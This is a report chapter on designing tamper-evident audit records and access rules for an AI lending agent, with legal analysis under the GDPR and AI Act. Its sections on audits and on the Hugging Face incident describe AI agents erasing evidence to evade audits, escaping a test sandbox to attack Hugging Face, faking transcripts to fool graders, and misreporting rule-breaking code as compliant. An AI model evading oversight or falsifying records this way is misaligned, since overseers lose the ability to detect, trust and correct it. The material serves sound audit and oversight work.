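Alerts and overrides usually come within minutes, so a short period is enough to catch them. Complaints can take weeks or months, because the applicant first has to receive the letter, suspect a mistake and find out how to object. The lender should therefore keep deep records for as long as applicants are allowed to complain. Ninety days of deep records would take up about 90 GB for this lender and 90 TB for a company that makes a million similar decisions a day. If that much storage is too expensive for the larger company, it could keep records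 of refusals for longer than records of approvals, since few people complain about being approved.

Better triggers would have saved the record at the time. The score was only 0.04 below the threshold, and the officer confirmed the refusal without opening the payslip. Software can detect both facts, so a rule could have saved every close refusal with an unopened source document, including this one. But triggers find only the kinds of fault that somebody expected. The cases they save are also more likely than others to contain a fault, so counting faults in those cases would overstate how common faults are. A lender that wants to estimate its error rate still needs a random sample, which it has to label separately.

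When the investigator confirms a fault, such as a misread payslip, the lender should stop deleting the deep records of all applications that the same version of the agent processed, because other applicants may have lost a loan in the same way without knowing it.

The lender has a conflict of interest because it chooses how long to keep the deep record, and a short period would destroy evidence against it. Deletion should follow a fixed schedule that staff can't shorten for a single case, and a complaint should suspend it automatically. The intermediate record should state when the software deleted the deep record and under which rule. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs may also limit how early the lender can delete. The minimum clearly covers automatic event logs, but it is less certain to cover a scanned payslip, so a cautious lender would keep the scan for the full six months.

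## Checking that the record is unaltered, complete and sufficient

The lender keeps record LN-04417, even though an applicant or a regulator may use it against the lender. A reviewer therefore has to check whether anyone has changed the record, whether anything is missing, and whether it contains enough to reconstruct the decision. Software can detect changes very reliably. Detecting missing records requires help from someone outside the lender, and the best way to test whether a record is sufficient is to have someone try to reconstruct the decision from it.

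### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A hash stored beside a record offers little protection, because someone who changes the record can replace the hash as well. A hash chain makes this harder by using each record's hash to calculate the next one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number *i*, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous record, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. A common choice is SHA-256, which turns any input into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

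SHA-256 has too many steps to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the income in the record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0, and the two neighbouring records are invented.

| Record | Income | Stored hash | Hash if LN-04417 contained €4,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-04416 | €3,100 | 109 | 109 |
| LN-04417 | €2,400 | 794 | 600 |
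| LN-04418 | €2,900 | 595 | 563 |

For LN-04417, 31 × 109 + 2,400 is 5,779, which leaves a remainder of 794. Suppose an employee later changes €2,400 to €4,200 to hide the misreading but leaves the stored hashes alone. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 600 where the file contains 794. To avoid this, the employee would have to replace that hash and every later one. (The toy function would be useless in practice, because an income of €3,397 also gives 794.)

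The chain protects the record from accidental changes and from people who can edit one entry but not the rest. It doesn't show that an entry was correct when it was written.

### Proving that one record belongs among a million

A hash chain is inconvenient for a reviewer checking a single decision. To connect an early record to the latest hash, the reviewer has to recalculate every link in between. With a million records, that could take a million hashes, or 32 MB of data, even if each link used only a record's hash instead of its full text.

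A Merkle tree shortens the work. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For four records with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

If LN-04417 is the second record, its hash is *b*. To prove that it belongs, the lender gives the reviewer the record along with *a* and H(c ‖ d). The reviewer hashes the record to get *b*, hashes *a* and *b* together, hashes that result with H(c ‖ d), and checks that the final hash matches the root.

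Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one record among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The applicant could check that her record was among the million without receiving anyone else's. But she has to get the root from somebody she trusts, since a lender that can rebuild the tree can also give her a new root.

### Detecting missing records

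The same weakness makes it easy to omit records. If the lender removed LN-04417 from the toy chain and recalculated, LN-04418 would get a hash of 297, and the new chain, 109 and 297, would still be valid. Removing records from the end is even easier, because the lender doesn't have to recalculate anything.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source tool by Brian Kuan that writes an AI agent's actions into a hash chain, and makes the same point about missing records. It also says that a chain held by the operator proves that nobody altered or reordered anything. That claim seems too strong, because an operator that can recalculate the chain after deleting a record can also recalculate it after changing one.

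The remedy is a witness, someone outside the operator's control who periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness had stored "3 records, 595", the lender could no longer present the chain that ends in 297. As the trail grows, an auditor can recalculate the hashes of its first three records and check that the last is still 595. The witness never needs to see an application, so a trade body or an audit firm could do the job cheaply. Kuan plans to fund the project with a paid witness service, which gives him an interest in the argument, but the reasoning holds whoever provides the service.

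The loan officer confirmed the refusal at 10:42:50, so if the witness stored a hash at 11:00, the lender had about 17 minutes to rewrite the record undetected. That gap is tolerable for a complaint that arrives five weeks later, but would be less so for an agent that could detect its own mistake and alter the record within seconds.

A witness can't help with a record that was never written, but the lender can reduce the risk of missing records by putting the recorder outside the agent's reach. All the agent's tool calls would pass through a separate program that records each one before forwarding it. The agent would have no password for the recorder's storage, which would accept new entries but no edits. If the recorder failed, the calls would have to stop too, or every breakdown would leave a gap. Kuan's package runs inside the agent's own software, which makes it easy to install but more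 exposed to an agent that can run code on the same machine. The package can also collect logs from a gateway, which would be the safer source here.

An auditor can look for missing records by starting from documents the recorder didn't produce, such as the lender's refusal letters or the provider's bills for model calls. The auditor could pick 100 refusal letters at random and look for the record of each decision. If the auditor found all 100 records, they could be 95% confident that records were missing for fewer than about 3% of the letters.

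### Audits and the incentive to hide evidence

These precautions matter more if the agent has a reason to hide something. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden modelled this problem in an October 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) sets out the model's assumptions. A provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its work. The agent can take an authorised path or an unauthorised one, and can spend effort making an unauthorised action harder to detect.

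In the model, more inspection deters some violations and gives the agents that still commit them a stronger reason to hide the evidence. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. An agent gains 1 point by breaking a rule and loses 15 if caught. The auditor always finds the violation in an inspected case unless the agent has given up points to erase the evidence.

| What erasing the evidence costs the agent | With 5% of cases audited | With 10% of cases audited |
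|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | Breaks the rule openly | Obeys the rule |
| 0.9 points | Breaks the rule openly | Breaks the rule and erases the evidence |

At 5%, the expected penalty is 0.75 points, which is less than the gain and less than either agent would lose by erasing the evidence. At 10%, the expected penalty is 1.5 points, so breaking the rule openly is no longer worthwhile. An agent that loses only 0.9 points by erasing the evidence still gains 0.1 points overall. The auditor now finds no violations, although one of the two agents is still committing them.

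Gans and Holden find that even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't learn before it acts which cases the auditor has chosen, and the provider can build a large enough penalty into the agent's objective. If the agent can erase all the evidence while giving up few points, larger penalties alone can't guarantee detection. In the example, a penalty of 1,000 points would make no difference to the agent that gives up 0.9.

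A lender that rents its model can't set penalties in the model's training, but it can do something about the other two conditions. It can keep the evidence on a system that the agent can't write to. It can also draw the audit sample only after the witness has stored the hash, when the agent has nothing left to learn or change. Audits during a task are harder to hide. *Blindfold* (2026) addresses this by running the same step twice, with and without the audit, and showing the agent output only from the run without it.

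The model's predictions apply to agents that weigh costs and benefits consistently, and Gans and Holden did not test them on real agents. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports more mixed results from an experiment on coding agents that cheat. The threat of review deterred one model, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped this kind of cheating in every model. Stating a rule takes almost no effort, so the lender should do it whatever it decides about audits. In the same experiment, 22% of the agents' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant.

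The model also covers tasks that an agent can't complete. If the agent gets credit only for finishing, and the worst that can happen is losing that credit, it can have more reason to make an unauthorised attempt than to stop. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for recognising that the task is impossible. For the lender, this would mean giving the agent credit for reporting that it can't read a payslip.

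### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

A permanent chain conflicts with the right to erasure in European data protection law. People can have their personal data deleted in some circumstances, though an organisation may keep what it needs for a legal duty or claim. If the payslip were part of the chained record, deleting it would make the chain fail its check.

The solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. Each link contains a decision identifier, a time and a hash of the full record, which the lender stores elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the lender deletes the full record but keeps the link. The hashes in the chain still match, because they never depended directly on the record's text. The lender records the deletion in a new link.

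Backups can make the payslip difficult to delete, because copies may be on several machines. The lender can encrypt each record with a separate key and destroy that key when the record is due for deletion. All the copies then become unreadable, provided nobody has kept a copy of the key.

The hash left behind can still reveal the income if the lender hashed only the figure itself, such as "2400". Anyone who has the hash can try each possible amount until one matches, and an ordinary laptop can hash all 20,000 whole-euro amounts up to €20,000 a month in a fraction of a second. The same attack works on dates of birth, postcodes and yes-or-no answers.

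To prevent this, the software should add a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

stored hash = H(salt ‖ 2400)

A random 32-byte salt makes it infeasible to try every combination of salt and income. Unlike the salts that websites store beside hashed passwords, this one has to stay secret, because anyone who knew it would only have to try 20,000 amounts. The lender should store the salt with the full record and delete both together. While the record exists, the lender can give the applicant her salt so that she can check which income the hash represents.

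Salts are also necessary in a Merkle tree. A proof for one applicant includes the hash of a neighbouring record, and somebody who knew most of that record's contents might guess the rest.

Removing sensitive text by pattern matching is a weaker safeguard. Kuan's tool hashes the values an agent uses and keeps a summary, from which it removes text in common formats for secrets and personal data. Pattern matching can identify a bank account number by its format, but not whether "2400" is an income, a price or a room number.

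### Having an outsider reconstruct the decision

A trail can pass every check so far and still lack the fields that reviewers need. The people who built the system are poor judges of whether anything is missing, because they fill gaps from memory without noticing. Someone outside the team should try to reconstruct decisions from the records alone.

The lender could run the exercise like this:

1. Choose 20 or 30 past decisions at random, and add several with faults that the team already understands.
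2. Give the records to someone who has never worked on the system and may not ask the team anything.
3. Have that person answer a fixed list of questions about each decision, citing the entry behind each answer and marking it "established", "inferred" or "cannot tell".
4. Compare the answers with what the team knows.

An answer of "cannot tell" points to a missing field. A wrong answer marked "established" is worse, because the record misled a careful reader.

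The questions should come from likely reviewers. Chernov's six questions about rejected alternatives would be a reasonable start. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outsiders should be able to establish after an agent misbehaves, including which models were involved and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the agent tried to deceive anyone. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), who study how to investigate AI assistants, raise the problem of distinguishing what the assistant did from what its user requested, knew or intended.

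If the reader fails to find the error, the lender has to find out whether the record lacked the necessary information or the reader missed it. The lender could give a second person the same record, then give both people a fuller one. If the second person finds the error in the first record, that record contained the necessary information. If both people find it only in the fuller record, the first record was too thin.

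### How well software locates the failing step

The lender may want software to do some of this reading. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 ways of auditing agents, from fixed rules to language models acting as judges. It points out that a poor score, like a failed reconstruction, can result from either a thin record or a weak method.

One of their tests uses Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs in which people have marked the step that caused the failure. The methods had to identify that step in 126 runs. The best method was right 45.2% of the time and the worst 4.8%, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. At these rates, software can suggest where a reviewer should look first, but the lender shouldn't let it close a complaint.

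Deciding whether a run failed at all is a different task. CatchBench scores methods on this task by how often they rank a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Runs | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (SWE-Gym), after the run | 376 | 32–85% |
| Customer service tasks (tau-bench), after the run | 660 | 49–67% |
| Coding tasks, during the run | 376 | 53–82% |
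| Customer service tasks, during the run | 660 | 54–65% |

Customer service is the closer match to lending, and on those tasks even the best method was wrong about a third of the time with the complete trace. CatchBench also lists another benchmark, TRAIL, which has 148 traces with errors labelled by people, but it doesn't score its methods on those traces.

CatchBench also tested whether methods do better when they know how the steps depend on each other, which is the kind of information a component graph contains. On the coding tasks, this seemed to raise the score by 14.7 percentage points, but the gain disappeared when Zhao and colleagues adjusted more flexibly for the length of each run. This suggests that the method had largely been relying on length. On the customer service tasks, a gain of about 4.5 points remained. Tracing one figure back to a payslip is a different task from spotting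 a failure among hundreds of runs, so these results don't undermine using a graph for that purpose.

Anyone who plans to plant errors in test records can learn from the benchmark's mistakes. In one of its sources, the permission that an agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule based only on the order found all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms. In another set, Zhao and colleagues had planted faults in real runs, but a simple check could detect every edit by the mark it left, so they gave no weight to results on those faults. A lender that plants wrong incomes should make sure they can't be found through an unrelated pattern, such as all ending in "00" or all arriving on a Friday.

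### What the records of the Hugging Face incident could establish

In July 2026, several organisations had to use whatever records survived to reconstruct what a large number of AI agents had done. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

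| Investigator | Main surviving records | What they could establish | What was missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 logged actions | Order of events, passwords and keys affected, real damage as opposed to decoys | Which model it was and who was running it |
| OpenAI | Its own system logs, the agents' transcripts and files they had stored elsewhere | That its agents were responsible, and a timeline going back to April | Why nobody had connected the earlier warnings |
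| METR and Redwood Research | About 1.2 million message board entries and 1,300 transcripts | How the agents cooperated and what reasons they wrote down | Exact times, some of the activity, and whether every entry was genuine |

Neither company could have solved the case alone. When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the agents' outside account. These shared details linked the two companies' records,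 much as a decision identifier links the lender's record to the scoring service's log.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. An alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. An internal team had also seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's online account, the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not see the significance of the team's findings. The evidence existed more than a month before the break-in, so better logging alone would not have been enough.

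The investigators also disagree about motive. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 recovered actions and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its report. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's marking software worked. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible.

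Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who carried out the METR and Redwood review, could read the agents' messages and chains of thought, while Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive from their actions. Their account is therefore probably better supported, even though a chain of thought may not reflect an agent's actual reasoning and OpenAI had access to the same transcripts. OpenAI's figures fit the concern about impossible tasks in Gans and Holden's model. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

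### Gaps and false entries in the surviving records

Wijk and colleagues estimated how much was missing from the transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest had disappeared when the agents' working environments reset. The researchers also depended on OpenAI to choose and supply the data. They had about 285 transcripts on their first two visits and received a fuller set of 1,196 only on the third, after they had pointed out gaps.

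The transcripts had start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI said it didn't have time to reconstruct these. Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording the time of each action as it happened would have made this work unnecessary and the sequence of events more certain.

Some entries were false. The agents wrongly believed that the marking software would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to fake them. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when a different one had run. In one, a test command should have returned "REAL", but the transcript contained "SPOOFTEST". The examples Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The preparations for each fake were visible in the transcript, so investigators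 could search for those.

OpenAI's report appears to contradict this. It says that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Perhaps OpenAI was describing different attempts or different logs from the transcripts it gave the reviewers, but neither report makes this clear. If the system that received each command had kept its own log, someone could compare that log with the transcripts.

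The message board had a similar problem, because OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the server to edit or delete entries. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had done so, but couldn't rule it out. A hash stored with an outside witness before 19 July would have shown whether the entries written up to then had been altered.

Conclusions from such records need careful wording. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "No bulk extraction appeared in the reviewed logs" doesn't mean that nothing left the system. So a lender that finds no other misread payslips should state which applications it checked, over what period, and how many of their records survived.

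### Using AI to read what people can't

Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one of the 17,600 actions every minute would need 12 days without a break. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse its log and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. A lender would have less trouble with safety filters, but it would have the same reason to keep payslips on its own computers.

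Wijk and colleagues had far more to read, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and their AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. The analysts were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a harmful change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the model had lied.

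An organisation in this position should use a model from a different family where it can, and have people check a random sample of the results against the original entries. It could also hide a few known facts in the material and see whether the analysts report them.

People still have to review what the software flags, which can become the bottleneck. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm, and finds that more monitoring can produce congestion rather than deterrence. When human reviewers are scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as how much the system detects.

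Suppose 30 of the lender's 1,000 daily decisions are wrong. Its software flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones, so 27 of its 124 flags are real errors. If the staff can check only 40 flags a day, chosen at random, they find about 9 errors. If the software flagged every wrong decision, they would still find about 9. Halving the false alarms instead would raise that to about 14.

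## Deciding who may see which parts of the record

Every check described so far requires somebody to read the record, and LN-04417 contains details that the applicant, the loan officer, the lender or the model's provider might want to keep private. The harm from revealing a field depends on who reads it, so ranking the fields by sensitivity isn't enough to decide access. Most of the lender's staff don't need to see the payslip, for example, but the applicant uploaded it herself. To justify a restriction, the lender should therefore name the field, the reader, and the harm that would follow if that reader saw it. If the lender can't name all three, its reason for the restriction may well be a pretext.

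### Six reasons and their pretexts

Protecting personal data is a good reason to keep the payslip from colleagues who are merely curious, but not from the applicant. A lender that refuses to show her the file "for data protection reasons" misreads the law, which supports her access to it.

Disclosing other people's data takes more care. The record describes the officer's conduct, and the payslip could show a joint bank account. The lender can usually remove the other person's details and disclose the rest, so withholding the whole document is suspicious. It also matters whether the people concerned want secrecy. OpenAI asked a Californian court to seal ChatGPT's conversations with the attacker in a fatal school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, partly because of the Canadian police investigation. The judge noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for the conversations to be sealed,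 according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), and the provincial government opposed sealing them.

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The weights of the scoring model probably qualify, and the threshold of 0.65 might. The misread income does not, because a wrong figure for one person's salary has no commercial value. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic functions of a system are proprietary.

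The fourth reason is that a competitor can train its own model on another model's chain of thought and so acquire some of its abilities cheaply, a technique called distillation. This takes many examples, so one reasoning trace about one payslip would teach a competitor almost nothing, but at 1,000 decisions a day the lender accumulates 365,000 traces a year. The risk justifies limits on bulk copying, which the provider may insist on in its contract, but it hardly justifies hiding a single trace from the auditor of a disputed decision.

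Security details are worth hiding while an attacker could use them, so the lender shouldn't publish which payslip layouts its agent misreads until it has fixed the fault. After that, keeping the fault secret mostly protects the lender from the applicants it wrongly refused. Security restrictions can also be narrow. In the Tumbler Ridge order, Infobae reports, the judge allowed OpenAI to black out only practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, plus one name.

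The last reason is that applicants could game the decision rules if they knew them. How serious this is depends on how easily someone can change a factor in the decision without becoming a better borrower. If the scoring model gave extra points to people who filled in the form slowly, publishing that fact would make the rule useless, because anyone can type slowly. By contrast, an applicant who learns that an income of about €3,050 would have been enough can earn more, borrow less or forge a payslip, and the lender can check for forgery. The risk of gaming is therefore a much stronger reason to keep fraud checks secret than affordability rules, and it is never a reason to withhold which income the lender used.

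### What the applicant can demand under the GDPR

The leading case on these questions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency had also told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which explained neither the refusal nor the contradiction.

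CK relied on the right to "meaningful information" about automated decisions under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that the agency claimed its calculation logic and exact data sources were secret. The agency could cite an Austrian law that generally ruled out access where disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

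An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the personal data used to score her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. That list would have contained other people's data.

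The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the loan applicant, that could mean telling her that an income of €4,200 would have raised her score from 0.61 to 0.72.

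If a company believes the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company may still win, but it can no longer decide the matter itself. The Austrian rule was incompatible with this because it settled the outcome in advance.

For the loan applicant, the judgment's paragraph on checking personal data matters more than its better-known part on explanations. The Court treated the right to check that one's data are correct, which comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), as separate from the right to an explanation in point (h). The explanation right is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing, so the lender might argue that it doesn't cover this refusal because an officer confirmed it. The lender would have to overcome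 the fact that the officer took 40 seconds and didn't open the payslip. Even if the argument succeeded, the applicant could still ask for the personal data the lender held about her, including the €2,400 figure.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues for the same procedure under the AI Act. The company would have to substantiate its trade secrecy claim, an authority would decide and record its reasons, and disclosure would remain as full as possible. The paper mainly concerns the summaries of training data that developers of general-purpose models must publish, so its argument applies to decision records by analogy.

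### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of a decision. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right should cover a refusal that an officer confirmed, where the GDPR right is doubtful. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right.

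The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right, and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The article itself doesn't list any fields, so a lender might try to answer "affordability, as assessed by software and confirmed by an officer", which names the main element but hides the error.

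It is also unclear when applicants can rely on Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the summer's amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and those sections include the rules for classifying such systems. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect before December 2027, but preparing its answers now would be safer.

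Authorities can see much more. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority that already supervises a regulated lender's finances normally supervises its AI systems too. Providers must give such authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and test data, as far as the authorities' tasks require it. An authority can obtain source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and has exhausted tests based on the other material or found them insufficient.

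That article mainly covers how the system was built, but authorities can get records of a single decision under other provisions. Article 21 of the Act gives them access to automatic logs that a provider controls. The GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain all personal data and any other information it needs for its work, which should cover all of LN-04417.

Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists trade secrets among the things they must protect, alongside the effective implementation of the Act. The lender can ask the supervisor to protect the scoring model's details, but Article 78 does not entitle it to refuse disclosure. Margoni and King describe the article as protecting a confidential channel to the regulator, within the limits set by trade secrets law.

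### The United States and the ChatGPT logs

American applicants automatically get less. A lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, as mentioned earlier, but does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that gave "income" as the reason could therefore be adequate without stating the figure. But American litigants can get a great deal through discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other before trial.

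The dispute over ChatGPT's logs shows that parties to a lawsuit can seek access to millions of users' conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles in training, and its case is now part of a group of 16 copyright lawsuits. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) describes how the news organisations asked for 120 million conversation logs and accepted OpenAI's counter-offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

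Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused because she found that conversations without copied articles were relevant too, as they could show whether ChatGPT's answers competed with the originals. OpenAI objected that this would invade the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere, but thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had kept, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with the material. He also observed that users had submitted their conversations voluntarily.

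Because Stein was reviewing another judge's ruling, he applied a deferential test. He found the ruling "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He may have upheld it even though he would have drawn the line elsewhere himself.

The sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded business and education accounts and customers who use OpenAI's programming interface, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company masked personal details and set up controls intended to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. In it, OpenAI also complains that the Times had earlier asked the court to make the company keep all chats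 indefinitely, including those users had deleted.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. In July the news organisations asked for sanctions that could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20-million-log sample in its defence. They accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis. OpenAI denies breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

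Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 2 November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can settle claims without a trial. The request for sanctions also appears to be undecided.

If the invented lender were American, it should expect something similar. If another applicant sued it for discrimination, a court might order it to produce thousands of files, including LN-04417. The applicant in that file also submitted her payslip voluntarily, and she might never hear that a stranger's lawyers had read it. The lender can prepare by storing identifying details separately from the figures a court is likely to need, so that it can remove the details and keep the figures intact.

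### How the access controls work

Suppose the applicant complains five weeks after the refusal, and an outside auditor asks to open LN-04417 on 4 May 2026. The lender's software makes several checks before it shows anything.

The auditor first logs in with a password and a physical security key. Confirming the applicant's identity is harder because the decision identifier is printed on a letter that a flatmate could open. The lender should therefore also check something it verified when she applied, such as her bank login. The lender shouldn't require more proof of identity to release her data than it required when it collected the data.

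The software then looks up the auditor's role, a named set of permissions that an administrator gives to everyone doing the same job. The "outside auditor" role lets the auditor open traces but not change them. The role alone would let the auditor browse every applicant's file, so the software also requires the request to quote the number of an open case that concerns LN-04417 and is assigned to this auditor.

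Next, the software makes a copy of the record and redacts some fields in it, leaving the original intact. Each gap should be labeled with the kind of information removed, who removed it and why, because an unexplained gap looks the same as a field the lender never recorded.

Redaction would normally make the record fail its hash check. The lender can avoid this by salting and hashing each field separately, then hashing the results together. With two fields, the calculation is

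record hash = H( H(s₁ ‖ income) ‖ H(s₂ ‖ bank account) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the secret salts. The auditor receives the income and s₁, but only the finished hash of the bank account. This is enough to recalculate the record hash and compare it with the one in the chain.

Access ends when the case closes or after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless somebody renews it. A time limit can't recall a copy the auditor has already made, so for the most sensitive fields the software should allow viewing but not downloading. (Nobody can stop a determined reader from photographing the screen.)

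Some requests, such as exporting hundreds of traces or finding out who officer R-118 is, should need approval from two people. At least one of them should come from outside the department under review. The participants in Yan's experiment let through 40% of an agent's excessive actions. Two approvers with that error rate would both approve a bad request about 16% of the time if they judged it independently, but 40% of the time if the second simply trusted the first.

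Staff need a way to bypass these controls in an emergency. An engineer who discovers at 3 a.m. that the agent is emailing payslips to the wrong people can't wait for two managers to approve access. Emergency access, which engineers call "break-glass" access, opens the record immediately, alerts someone else, and requires a written reason by the next day. If staff use it every week, either they are abusing it or the normal procedure is too slow.

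The software logs every step, including refusals. An entry might read: "4 May 2026, 09:02 UTC; auditor A-07; case C-2091; viewed payslip and extracted income; no copy made." The people whose access the log records must not be able to edit it, so it needs the same protection as the audit trail, with an outside witness. The absence of an entry can also be useful. For example, if the lender rejects the complaint and the log shows that no one opened the payslip, the applicant has a good reason to ask for another review.

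### The access table for the loan decision

In this table, "full" means everything the lender holds. Staff and auditors need an open case number for anything beyond the outcome.

| Reviewer | Outcome and reason | Payslip and income used | Score, threshold and rules | Prompts and chain of thought | Officer's review | Model and replay information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Full | Full | Score, threshold, what would change the result | Passages about her, on request | Full, without the name | None |
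| Operator | Full | Income and the matching payslip line | Full | Full | Team totals | Full |
| Internal investigator | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full, under a pseudonym | Full |
| Outside auditor | Full | Irrelevant details removed | Full | Full, viewing only | Full, under a pseudonym | Tests on request |
| Regulator | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full; source code on the conditions in Article 74 |
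| Court | As ordered | As ordered | As ordered | As ordered | As ordered | As ordered |

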